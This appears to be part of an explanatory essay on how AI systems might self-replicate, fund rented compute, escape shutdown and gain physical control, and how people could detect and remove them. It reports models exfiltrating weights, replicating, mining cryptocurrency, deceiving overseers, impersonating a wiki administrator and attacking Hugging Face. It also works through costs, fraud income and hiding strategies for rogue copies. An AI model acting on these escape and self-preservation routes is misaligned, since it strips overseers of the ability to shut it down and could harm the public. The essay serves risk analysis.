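In another experiment, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a different small model running on unfamiliar hardware, and succeeded on eight of nine types. Its success rate was 45 percent at first and between 61 and 84 percent in later generations, which could read their predecessors' notes. Access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the Qwen model didn't ask useful questions.

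The test of whether models could actually spread used eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the smaller open models could do individual steps but couldn't combine them.

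Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", noting that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the devices required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a more basic objection, that the model in control, GLM-5.2, ran somewhere else. It was installing Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had not shown it could continue the process, so turning off GLM-5.2 would have ended the outbreak. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can spread a small one, but not that the small one can spread itself.

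Even a successful outbreak would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than 2 million devices at its peak. Zhou and Freeman calculated that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the split-up Gemma, which together would produce only as much text as 40 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Anyone could rent 40 H100s for about $73,000 to $117,000 a month at the prices Air and colleagues give. The advantage of the infected devices is that no single company could turn them all off.

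### Whether models try to replicate

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the model to replicate. UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, but Air and colleagues note that the ability AISI measured rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason to. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to take a copy of its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent in the comparison trials. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they managed a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. An agent could also take computing power without trying to copy itself. Live Science describes a December 2025 study in which an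 experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

### Can an AI on rented machines be switched off?

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay how an AI could escape onto rented computers. The AI contacts a cloud company and starts running on the company's chips. Aguirre said nobody can turn it off, because either it pays for the service itself or the people paying don't know it is there.

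If an AI rents servers from a single cloud company, that company can shut it down at any time. The company also has billing and customer records that could help it find the AI, unlike the owners of a million hacked television boxes. But it may see only a customer who pays on time, whereas the developer knows the model well. The AI would be much harder to shut down if it had accounts at 20 companies in several countries, since investigators would have to identify all of them.

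In the same article, Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, argued the opposite, calling replication on other systems "completely unrealistic" because today's smart models need massive data centres just to run. If models could replicate this way, escape would be frightening, because a copy that people shut down in one place would appear in another. Air and colleagues had shown replication four months earlier, but with models much smaller than the ones Thickstun had in mind.

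The best models won't run on ordinary computers, as Thickstun says, but a single copy needs much less hardware than the massive data centre a developer uses to train a model and serve millions of customers at once. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would fill 5,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 63 chips could hold the weights, and 80 would leave some working space. Eighty chips would fill ten standard servers, which belong in a data centre but would take up only a small part of one.

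### What the copies would cost

The cost of running a copy on rented computers depends mostly on the size of the model. Air and colleagues put the price of two Nvidia H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour, or $2.50 to $4 each, and the price of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Running continuously for a month, the two H100s would cost about $3,700 to $5,800 and the A100 about $730 to $1,500.

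Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a large model that was a leading open one when it came out in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Thirteen H100s would just hold them, and two servers with 16 H100s in total would leave spare memory for running the model. An open model with twice as many parameters would cost roughly twice as much to run.

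| Model and chips per copy | Monthly rent, one copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, one A100 | $730–1,460 | $73,000–146,000 | $7.3–14.6 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B, two H100s | $3,650–5,840 | $365,000–584,000 | $37–58 million |
| Kimi K2, 16 H100s | $29,000–47,000 | $2.9–4.7 million | $290–470 million |
| A 5-trillion-parameter model, 80 H100s | $146,000–234,000 | $15–23 million | $1.5–2.3 billion |

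The AI would need to earn these amounts each month just to cover rent. A hundred copies of Kimi K2 would occupy 1,600 chips, which a medium-sized company might rent without attracting much attention. Ten thousand copies would need 160,000 chips. An unknown customer could hardly rent that many quietly, and trying to would raise the price. Thickstun's objection is therefore weak for a small number of copies but strong for a very large one.

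However, one loaded copy of a model can work on many tasks at once, as it does when a company serves many customers. If each copy of Kimi K2 ran 50 agents (an illustrative number), rent would be about $580 to $930 per agent per month, and 200 loaded copies could run 10,000 agents for about $6 million to $9 million a month.

In the earlier freelancing example, which used invented prices, an agent took in about $83 for each job it attempted. At that rate, a hundred copies of Kimi K2 would have to attempt about 35,000 to 57,000 jobs a month to pay the rent. If each copy ran 50 agents, each agent would have to attempt one job every three or four days, which is a light workload for a model that can do the jobs. Finding that many clients every month, through accounts in other people's names, would be harder.

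In 2024 METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, analysed "rogue replication", the threat from AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. If they captured 5 percent of the income from one kind of email fraud, in which criminals impersonate a company's contacts, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Cloud companies might refuse to serve them, but METR thought they could rent computers through shell companies or buy gaming chips in shops.

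At today's prices, $300 million a year would rent about 540 to 860 loaded copies of Kimi K2, or tens of thousands of agents at 50 per copy. The 5 percent figure is the weak point, because human criminals now have AI tools too and would compete for the same victims. Fraud on that scale also gives thousands of people a reason to call the police and leaves payments that investigators can trace.

AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules, while models have become much better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

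### Winning by numbers

So far the question has been how an AI could afford a few hundred or a few thousand copies of itself. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the much larger number that a developer could run. Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together.

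The argument avoids much of the dispute about whether greater intelligence would let an AI gain power. Even if Barak and Edelman are right that extra intelligence is of little use in long-term strategy, a hundred million competent workers could do a great deal that a hundred could not. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that one can make the entire case for being extremely concerned while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human.

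The numbers come from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky imagined that the first AI able to do roughly any remote job would arrive around 2036. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

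That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's count, this is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money to rent more machines and research how to run more copies on each one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed gap, which is much smaller for Kimi K2. Its developer trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens, and it has about 32 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. The usual rule of thumb is that each token takes six calculations per active parameter in training and two when the model produces text. The computing used for training could therefore produce three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, or about 46.5 trillion. A copy writing 50 tokens per second produces about 1.6 billion in a year, so the same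 computing could run about 29,500 copies for a year.

This is roughly 10,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. The AI he imagined would take more than 300,000 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2, but only about 30 times as much to run. The gap between the computing needed for training and for running will grow towards his if future models need more data or more practice for each parameter. It may not grow if developers mainly make models larger, because larger models also take more computing to run.

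Even the smaller number, 29,500 copies, would supply the working hours of about 140,000 full-time employees, because a copy that runs day and night works nearly five times as many hours as one employee. A big developer also has far more computing power than Kimi K2's training used. But a workforce of 140,000 is comparable to that of a very large company, and companies of that size don't defeat humanity.

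### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against people. Copies of one model have an advantage over human conspirators because they start with the same goals, provided those goals are about the world and not each copy's own survival or success. Models from different companies may have goals that differ from each other's as much as from people's, and each might do better by making a deal with its owner than by joining a revolt.

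The copies would also need to communicate, and Karnofsky suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. But investigators can read email, and a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Secrecy also becomes harder as the number of copies grows. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, about 300 would do so on average.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the best real example so far of AIs cooperating without being told to. Hundreds of them worked together, though clumsily. But they shared a developer and had similar tasks, so they are a poor guide to whether AIs with different owners and goals would cooperate.

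In the interview, Karnofsky said that if safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones, they can help keep them in check, much as the law-abiding majority does with criminals. This depends on the safe ones really being safe. If most AIs come from a few models that share a hidden flaw, the number that seem safe would be falsely reassuring.

### Who owns the machines?

The training calculation gives the number of copies that a developer could run on machines it owns or rents. The developer chooses what the copies work on and can switch them off. Even hundreds of millions of AIs in company data centres would at first own no property and depend on the developer for electricity.

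Karnofsky argues that only some of the AIs need to be safe from shutdown. A modest amount of protected property, which he calls an "AI headquarters", could hold enough of them to earn money, recruit people and develop weapons. Human allies could buy the site and rent the servers in their own names, or the AIs could deceive a company about what its servers were doing. The other AIs would behave well until the headquarters was ready.

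The AIs could plausibly run a small headquarters on computers their developer does not control. A few hundred copies would fit in one building, which a few helpers could rent. But the headquarters would have only the strength of those few hundred copies. The argument is alarming because of the huge population of copies, most of which would still be on other people's machines. To use those copies, the AIs would have to turn them against the machines' owners faster than the owners could shut them down.

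Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because an escaped AI would find computers everywhere and little competition for them. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could hack or rent a few servers, make money and buy server space for more copies of itself.

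If each loaded copy of Kimi K2 earned twice its rent and spent the surplus on another copy, the number of copies would double every month, and one copy would become 10,000 in about 14 months. By then the copies would need hundreds of millions of dollars a month for rent. In late 2026 they would have to bid for chips against the AI companies, which would make this growth harder than in a world with few AIs and cheap, idle computers.

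## From influence online to control of institutions and the physical world

Ten thousand copies of a model on rented servers could sell a lot of work, but they would still need people to generate their electricity and to cool and repair the buildings that house them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that data centres and power grids depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and technicians. They also depend on chip factories, mines and the farms that feed everyone involved. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guessed in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems.

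People run the courts, police and armies. An AI with money can hire a lawyer, but a judge can freeze the money and police officers can seize the servers. To have decisive power, the AI would have to control these institutions or be able to do without them.

Writers on AI takeover have proposed three ways an AI could go from influence online to control of institutions and the physical world. It could invent technology that does the work of people and armies, seize machines already connected to the internet, or wait while people hand it more and more decisions because it decides better than they do.

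### New technology through unwitting helpers

Yudkowsky described the best-known version of the first route in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that physics allows a mind a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He thought such a mind would put all its creativity into finding faster ways to act on the physical world than through human hands. This was his reply to some people's view that the mind would be harmless because it could act only as fast as those hands.

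In Yudkowsky's example, the AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs and emails orders for them to commercial laboratories. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to combine the proteins. This produces a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has nanotechnology, meaning machines that work at the scale of molecules and can copy themselves. He thought this might take about a week, after which the AI would not need an army or anyone's cooperation.

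Yudkowsky offered the story as one imaginable path and warned that every added detail makes a story less probable. It assumes that such machines are possible, that proteins are a good starting point for them, and that the helper doesn't ask too many questions. The one-week timescale is the weakest part. Yudkowsky mentioned laboratories that promised results in 72 hours. At that speed, a week leaves time for only two successive orders, so the AI's designs would have to work almost at the first attempt. The AI would have about 19,000 years of thinking time to prepare them, but it couldn't get new experimental measurements by thinking alone.

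The first step of the story has since largely happened. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein shapes in 2020, and researchers now routinely design new proteins. Self-copying nanotechnology has not followed, which suggests that protein design was not the main obstacle. This is only moderate evidence against the scenario, since no superhuman mind has worked on the remaining steps.

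Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* is more general. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence grows explosively. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be cooperative and escaping if it needs to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

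Much of this scenario depends on the second phase, when the AI may acquire what Bostrom calls superpowers in strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. A skill counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that could research and plan better than everyone else put together would be very hard to stop, so the question is whether an AI could get that far ahead.

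The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but almost no power over them. Early humans had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had writing, metal tools or armies, so brains alone didn't produce most of the power people have now. An AI, however, would start with access to the knowledge people have accumulated since then.

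*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a longer story that deals more fully with the AI's dependence on people. As SuperSummary's guide to the book retells it, a company releases a model called Sable, which steals its own weights and runs a secret copy on 2,000 chips. Copies working for customers help it earn money, befriend lonely people and promote robotics research. Sable then starts to worry about rival AIs, but it can't kill everyone because it still needs workers to keep its data centres running.

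Sable's solution is to cause a pandemic that looks like one researcher's accident. Survivors need treatments that only Sable's copies can design, so people devote the world's AI chips to running those copies. The shortage of workers ends resistance to automation, and robots replace the people who died. Sable doesn't become superintelligent or develop nanotechnology until about three years after it left the laboratory.

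The plot depends on thousands of copies of Sable coordinating unnoticed, a disease behaving roughly as designed the first time it spreads, and factories producing robots in large numbers while a tenth of the population dies. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of people and still left carmakers short of chips for about two years. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, adds that the book gives Sable abilities the best models lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

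Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of their story as a prediction. They compare it to a game against a chess engine, where a person can't foresee the moves but can be confident of losing. But a chess engine starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while Sable starts with almost no resources, and most of the dispute is about how it would get them.

### What more thinking cannot speed up

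Lee set out the physical objection in detail in replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the labour of a million workers, and asked how it would build an army. Large factories would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise they were making killer robots. A deserted island would have no ports or airports, and building them could take years. Small workshops around the world could produce small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment. He accepts that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

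Simple arithmetic shows why speed of thought helps less than it seems to. If a project takes *A* years of thinking and *B* years of physical work, and an AI thinks *s* times faster than people, the project takes

*A*/*s* + *B* years.

Suppose a research project takes ten years of thinking and ten years of experiments. An AI that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes, but the project would still take ten years. To finish sooner, the AI would have to spend less time on experiments, by simulating some, running others at the same time or choosing them better. If a project needs 100 rounds of three-day experiments, and each round depends on the last, the experiments take 300 days. If better choices cut the number of rounds to 20, they take 60 days. An AI could therefore speed up physical research a great deal, but a project like this would still take much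 longer than a week.

Automated laboratories give some idea of what AI could do in the physical world. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders and software chooses the recipes, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins and cut the cost of making them by 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the materials. Both laboratories tried many variations on a known procedure, which is where automation helps most. An entirely new kind of machine would also need new instruments and procedures, which take longer to arrange.

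Lee also pointed to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting production might take decades. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects AIs to become good at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

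If Cotra is right, companies would pay to teach an AI much of this knowledge, so the AI wouldn't have to steal or invent that part. The obstacle would then shrink at the pace of ordinary business investment. This would help an AI working openly in factories much more than a secret AI headquarters.

### Machines that are already connected

An AI wouldn't need to build machines if it could take over existing ones. One of Lee's readers pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers follow a computer's packing instructions, so an AI that controlled the computer could send goods anywhere. Another system chooses routes for millions of drivers. Lee found the examples interesting but couldn't see how traffic jams and toy drones would lead to control of the world.

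Human attackers have already used online access to cause large physical effects. In December 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 230,000 people. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The hackers could interrupt the supply only until people bypassed the computers, which is possible only where staff still know how to operate the equipment manually.

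Access like this might be more useful for blackmail. In 2021 criminals infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million. An AI that could credibly threaten a whole country's electricity could demand much more than money. To govern by such threats, though, it would need to be able to carry them out repeatedly while engineers tried to find and close its way in. Cutting the power would also endanger the AI's own servers, unless they had a separate supply.

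Robots would give an AI a way to repair, build and fight. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* notes that the ways of causing physical harm now mostly depend on people, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. A robot workforce would remove that check. Robots can also be hacked, like other computers. In 2025, security researchers published a flaw in several models from the Chinese company Unitree that let an attacker take full control over Bluetooth. An infected robot could then infect others nearby.

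Few robots today are worth seizing. Cotra puts production of humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and says they are not very useful yet. She suspects that their software holds them back more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful, and Google DeepMind has already shown robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. Picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and he thinks no humanoid on sale does this nearly as well as a human hand.

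A hypothetical robot that handled one part a minute and succeeded 96 percent of the time would still need people to sort out about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. Lee sees a similar pattern in industry, with machines doing 95 to 99 percent of a job and people doing the rest, and expects it to last. A human army can cope with soldiers who make mistakes, but it also feeds, treats and replaces them. A robot army would need people to do the equivalent work until robots could maintain other robots.

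Lee concludes that people should avoid putting AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure. Following this advice would block much of this route, but, as another of his readers objected, it would also mean giving up much of what AI and robots could add to the economy.

### When people hand over the decisions

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe that requires no secret factory or break-in. The first of its two parts starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Trial and error can teach a system to reduce the number of reported crimes, but teaching it to prevent crime is much harder, because the easiest way to lower that number may be to discourage people from reporting.

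Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. Companies would use it to raise profits, police forces to lower complaints, and governments to appear to solve problems. People would notice some failures and correct the measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to design the corrections too, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Many people would get richer, so even well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Over time, human reasoning would lose its influence over where society was heading.

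In the second part, some of the systems seek influence for their own purposes. They behave well because being useful is the best way to get more responsibility. They continue to do so until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack might create such a moment, and the systems would then have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders find that an order has been ignored and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions.

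This is the patient AI of the decision model, except that its customers improve its chances of success, so it doesn't have to. The physical objection is also much weaker here, because people build the robots, train them on the unwritten knowledge and connect them to the factories, openly and for ordinary commercial reasons.

For an AI to gain control this way, people would still have to give up the ability to reverse its decisions, and they have done that less than the amount of automation might suggest. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades, and regulators later required automatic pauses. But hospitals and power grids can't stop for an afternoon as share trading can, so people there would need a working alternative to the AI, and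 companies often cut spending on alternatives that nobody uses.

Christiano made a similar point about reversing course in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from undoing the change. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose undoing it.

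Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose power even if AIs had no hidden goals. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Countries that live off oil revenue often depend less on their people's consent, and a state that lived off AI labour might depend on it hardly at all. Economic and political changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need human workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws can make it easier to replace more workers.

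One objection is that people would still have votes and own property. If AIs do what their owners and the law require, citizens could vote themselves a share of the wealth and keep it. Whether this would work depends on how well legal rights protect people who are no longer needed for anything. Many countries pay pensions to people who have stopped working, which is an encouraging precedent, but those pensioners live among workers who expect to retire too. An AI with misaligned goals could gain a great deal of influence just by being good at its job.

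One way to limit the handover would be to let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, but not govern society. The distinction is clear for driving and for passing laws, but much of the work of government falls between them. Deciding which companies to inspect, which patients to treat first or who gets a loan is a task, but together such decisions make up a large part of governing. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and a role in awarding public contracts. Rama kept legal responsibility, which is easy with one system and one kind of decision, but Christiano's scenario consists of thousands of such arrangements, none of which looks like a surrender of power.

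### How long an AI would need people

All three routes leave the AI dependent on human workers for some time. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, uses the title phrase for an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people, and considers such a population plausible within 5 to 10 years. It would have to run its own power plants, mines, chip factories and robot repair shops.

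In their debate, Cotra thought this more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening, with 50 years as his middle estimate. He is cautious because of his experience with robots. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They needed no technical breakthrough but still haven't spread that widely, probably because of repairs and thin profits.

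The two forecasts differ partly over how long robots last. Suppose production of humanoids starts at 10,000 a year and doubles every year, and that an AI population needs 10 million of them. If the robots rarely break, that takes about 10 years. If each one wears out after a week, the factories must build 520 million a year to keep 10 million working, which takes about 17 years. Poor durability therefore adds about seven years, as long as the doubling continues. More fundamentally, Lee doubts whether the doubling will start at all while cheaper, simpler machines with human helpers can do most jobs.

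*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that until an AI can do without people, harming those who maintain it would undermine its own survival. In the earlier decision model, success was worth 1 to the AI. If success left it with failing power stations and no spare parts, it would be worth far less, and taking power might not be worthwhile even if the AI were certain to succeed.

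This gives the AI a reason to keep industry running and people alive, but not to leave people in charge. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million people in India through Indian clerks, police officers and soldiers. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society in a similar way, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't tolerate it. British rule in India also depended on cooperation, and it ended after enough Indians stopped cooperating.

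An AI could also stop needing people before it was fully self-sufficient. It would need electricity and cooling from the first day without them, but it could go years without new chips. If 10 percent of its chips failed each year (an illustrative rate), 59 percent would still work after five years and 35 percent after ten. An AI confident that it could rebuild chip production in that time could act against people long before it had its own chip factory. It would also have far more electricity than it needed once homes and offices stopped using any.

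How long an AI waited would also depend on its rivals. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI could be extremely patient because it doesn't age. Sable couldn't wait, because other companies were building AIs that might have become stronger than it was. An AI with such rivals may act early and accept a damaged economy, or act because it mistakenly believes it can manage alone. An AI that needed only a few weeks to achieve its goal would have little reason to care whether anyone repaired its servers the next year.

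The fewer people an AI needs, the easier they would be to control. Tens of millions of workers in many countries can strike, vote or sabotage machines, and no AI could bribe or threaten each of them in secret. Cotra argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI and track that number as it shrinks.

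## Whether people and other AIs would notice and stop it

As long as an AI depends on millions of people, they have time to stop it. To do so, they have to notice that something is wrong, work out who or what is behind it, keep the AI from spreading and remove it from wherever it has already spread.

### From noticing to removal

An AI is easiest to notice when it does damage. A hospital soon reacts to an intruder that crashes its computers, but an AI that pays its cloud bills and does decent freelance work looks like any other customer or freelancer. OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the agents responsible were running on OpenAI's own machines.

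Noticing what an AI is doing helps its potential victims only if someone tells them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI apparently knew about its agents' activity on the German programmers' wiki many months before the public did. The agents had impersonated one of the wiki's administrators, using an account name that replaced the Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter.

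Even a victim that notices an attack may not know who is responsible. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. An AI could also leave false clues, as Russian hackers did when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics with code that pointed to North Korea.

Misjudging who is behind a cyberattack could be dangerous. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants played senior security advisers to the US president. They first faced a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in game time, they learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computer systems for no known reason. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating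 against China, for instance, would not stop a rogue AI and would make China less likely to help remove its copies from Chinese servers.

The scenario began after rogue AI agents had spread around the world, and many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Their view is a poor guide to what would happen if people caught an AI earlier, on its first hundred servers.

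War could make it harder to notice and stop such an AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that countries fighting smaller wars may deploy AI hastily, and that failures are harder to predict when many different AIs and people interact. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis and note that AI could also improve monitoring.

Once people know which AI is responsible, whoever controls the machines it runs on can stop it there. Governments may need new legal powers to make companies do so. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, US lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Such a law would work best against a closed model on an American company's servers, and would do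 little about an open model running on hacked television boxes or on servers in a country that refused to help.

Removing every copy of a harmful program can take much longer than containing it. The Conficker worm, a program that spreads by itself, began infecting Windows computers in late 2008, after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used. Security companies worked together to block the web addresses its operators could have used to send it instructions. Many years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines, but it did little harm because nobody was directing it. Copies of a capable AI could carry on without instructions, so blocking those instructions would achieve much less.

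People might also find an AI's base but be afraid to attack it. Karnofsky suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI headquarters could acquire enough weapons and human allies to deter an attack, as many fairly small countries do. Governments might also hesitate because they are unsure how large the threat is. These obstacles arise only once an AI is already powerful, which is another reason to act early.

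### A race between growth and removal

A simple model shows how much an early response matters. Suppose that each week the rogue copies start new ones equal to a share *g* of their number, and defenders remove a share *d*. If there are *N* copies this week, next week there will be

*N* × (1 + *g* − *d*).

The copies persist only if *g* is at least as large as *d*, and they multiply only if it is larger.

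The table shows two examples with invented numbers. Both start with 100 copies, and the defenders remove half of the copies each week once they notice them. At 20 percent weekly growth, the copies would double about every four weeks if nobody removed any, which is close to the growth rate in the earlier example where each copy earned twice its rent.

| Weekly growth (*g*) | Defenders notice at once | Defenders notice after 10 weeks |
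|---|---|---|
| 20% | No copies left after 13 weeks | 619 copies when noticed, none left 19 weeks later |
| 60% | About 1,200 copies after 26 weeks | About 11,000 copies when noticed, 51,000 after 26 weeks |

If the number of copies grows slowly, the defenders still succeed despite the delay, but they take longer. If it grows fast, they fail with or without the delay, but after half a year the delay leaves more than 40 times as many copies as there would be without it.

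Defenders can also fail by starting too late, because they have only so many people and tools. Suppose they can remove at most 200 copies a week, and the number of copies grows 20 percent a week. Once there are 1,000 copies, they produce 200 new ones a week, as many as defenders can remove. If nobody notices the original 100 copies, there are 892 after 12 weeks and 1,070 after 13. Defenders who start after 12 weeks can slowly remove them all, but those who start a week later fall further behind unless they find a way to remove more each week.

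Growth in the number of copies should slow as suitable chips become scarce, and removal may speed up once investigators learn to recognise the copies by their payments or software. But the copies that survive the first searches will tend to be the best hidden. Stopping the search early would be risky, because at 60 percent weekly growth a single missed copy becomes more than 100 in ten weeks.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

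The best evidence about whether AI companies could stop their own models comes from METR. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text in which those models reason before acting. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

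METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) sorts the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concludes that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

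The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially when the work was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, and a rogue deployment would need all three to last.

METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This matches what investigators later found at Hugging Face, so the assessment is better evidence of what agents with misaligned goals could have done than of whether such agents existed.

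Using the growth model, METR found that a company could remove rogue agents from its own machines much faster than they could spread, if it tried. But a company might not try. OpenAI staff, for example, saw several signs of trouble before the July break-in and let the tests continue.

METR disclosed the limits of its exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and companies could remove private information from the report. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which made the exercise more independent than some earlier evaluations.

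METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its later work covers parts of the question. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

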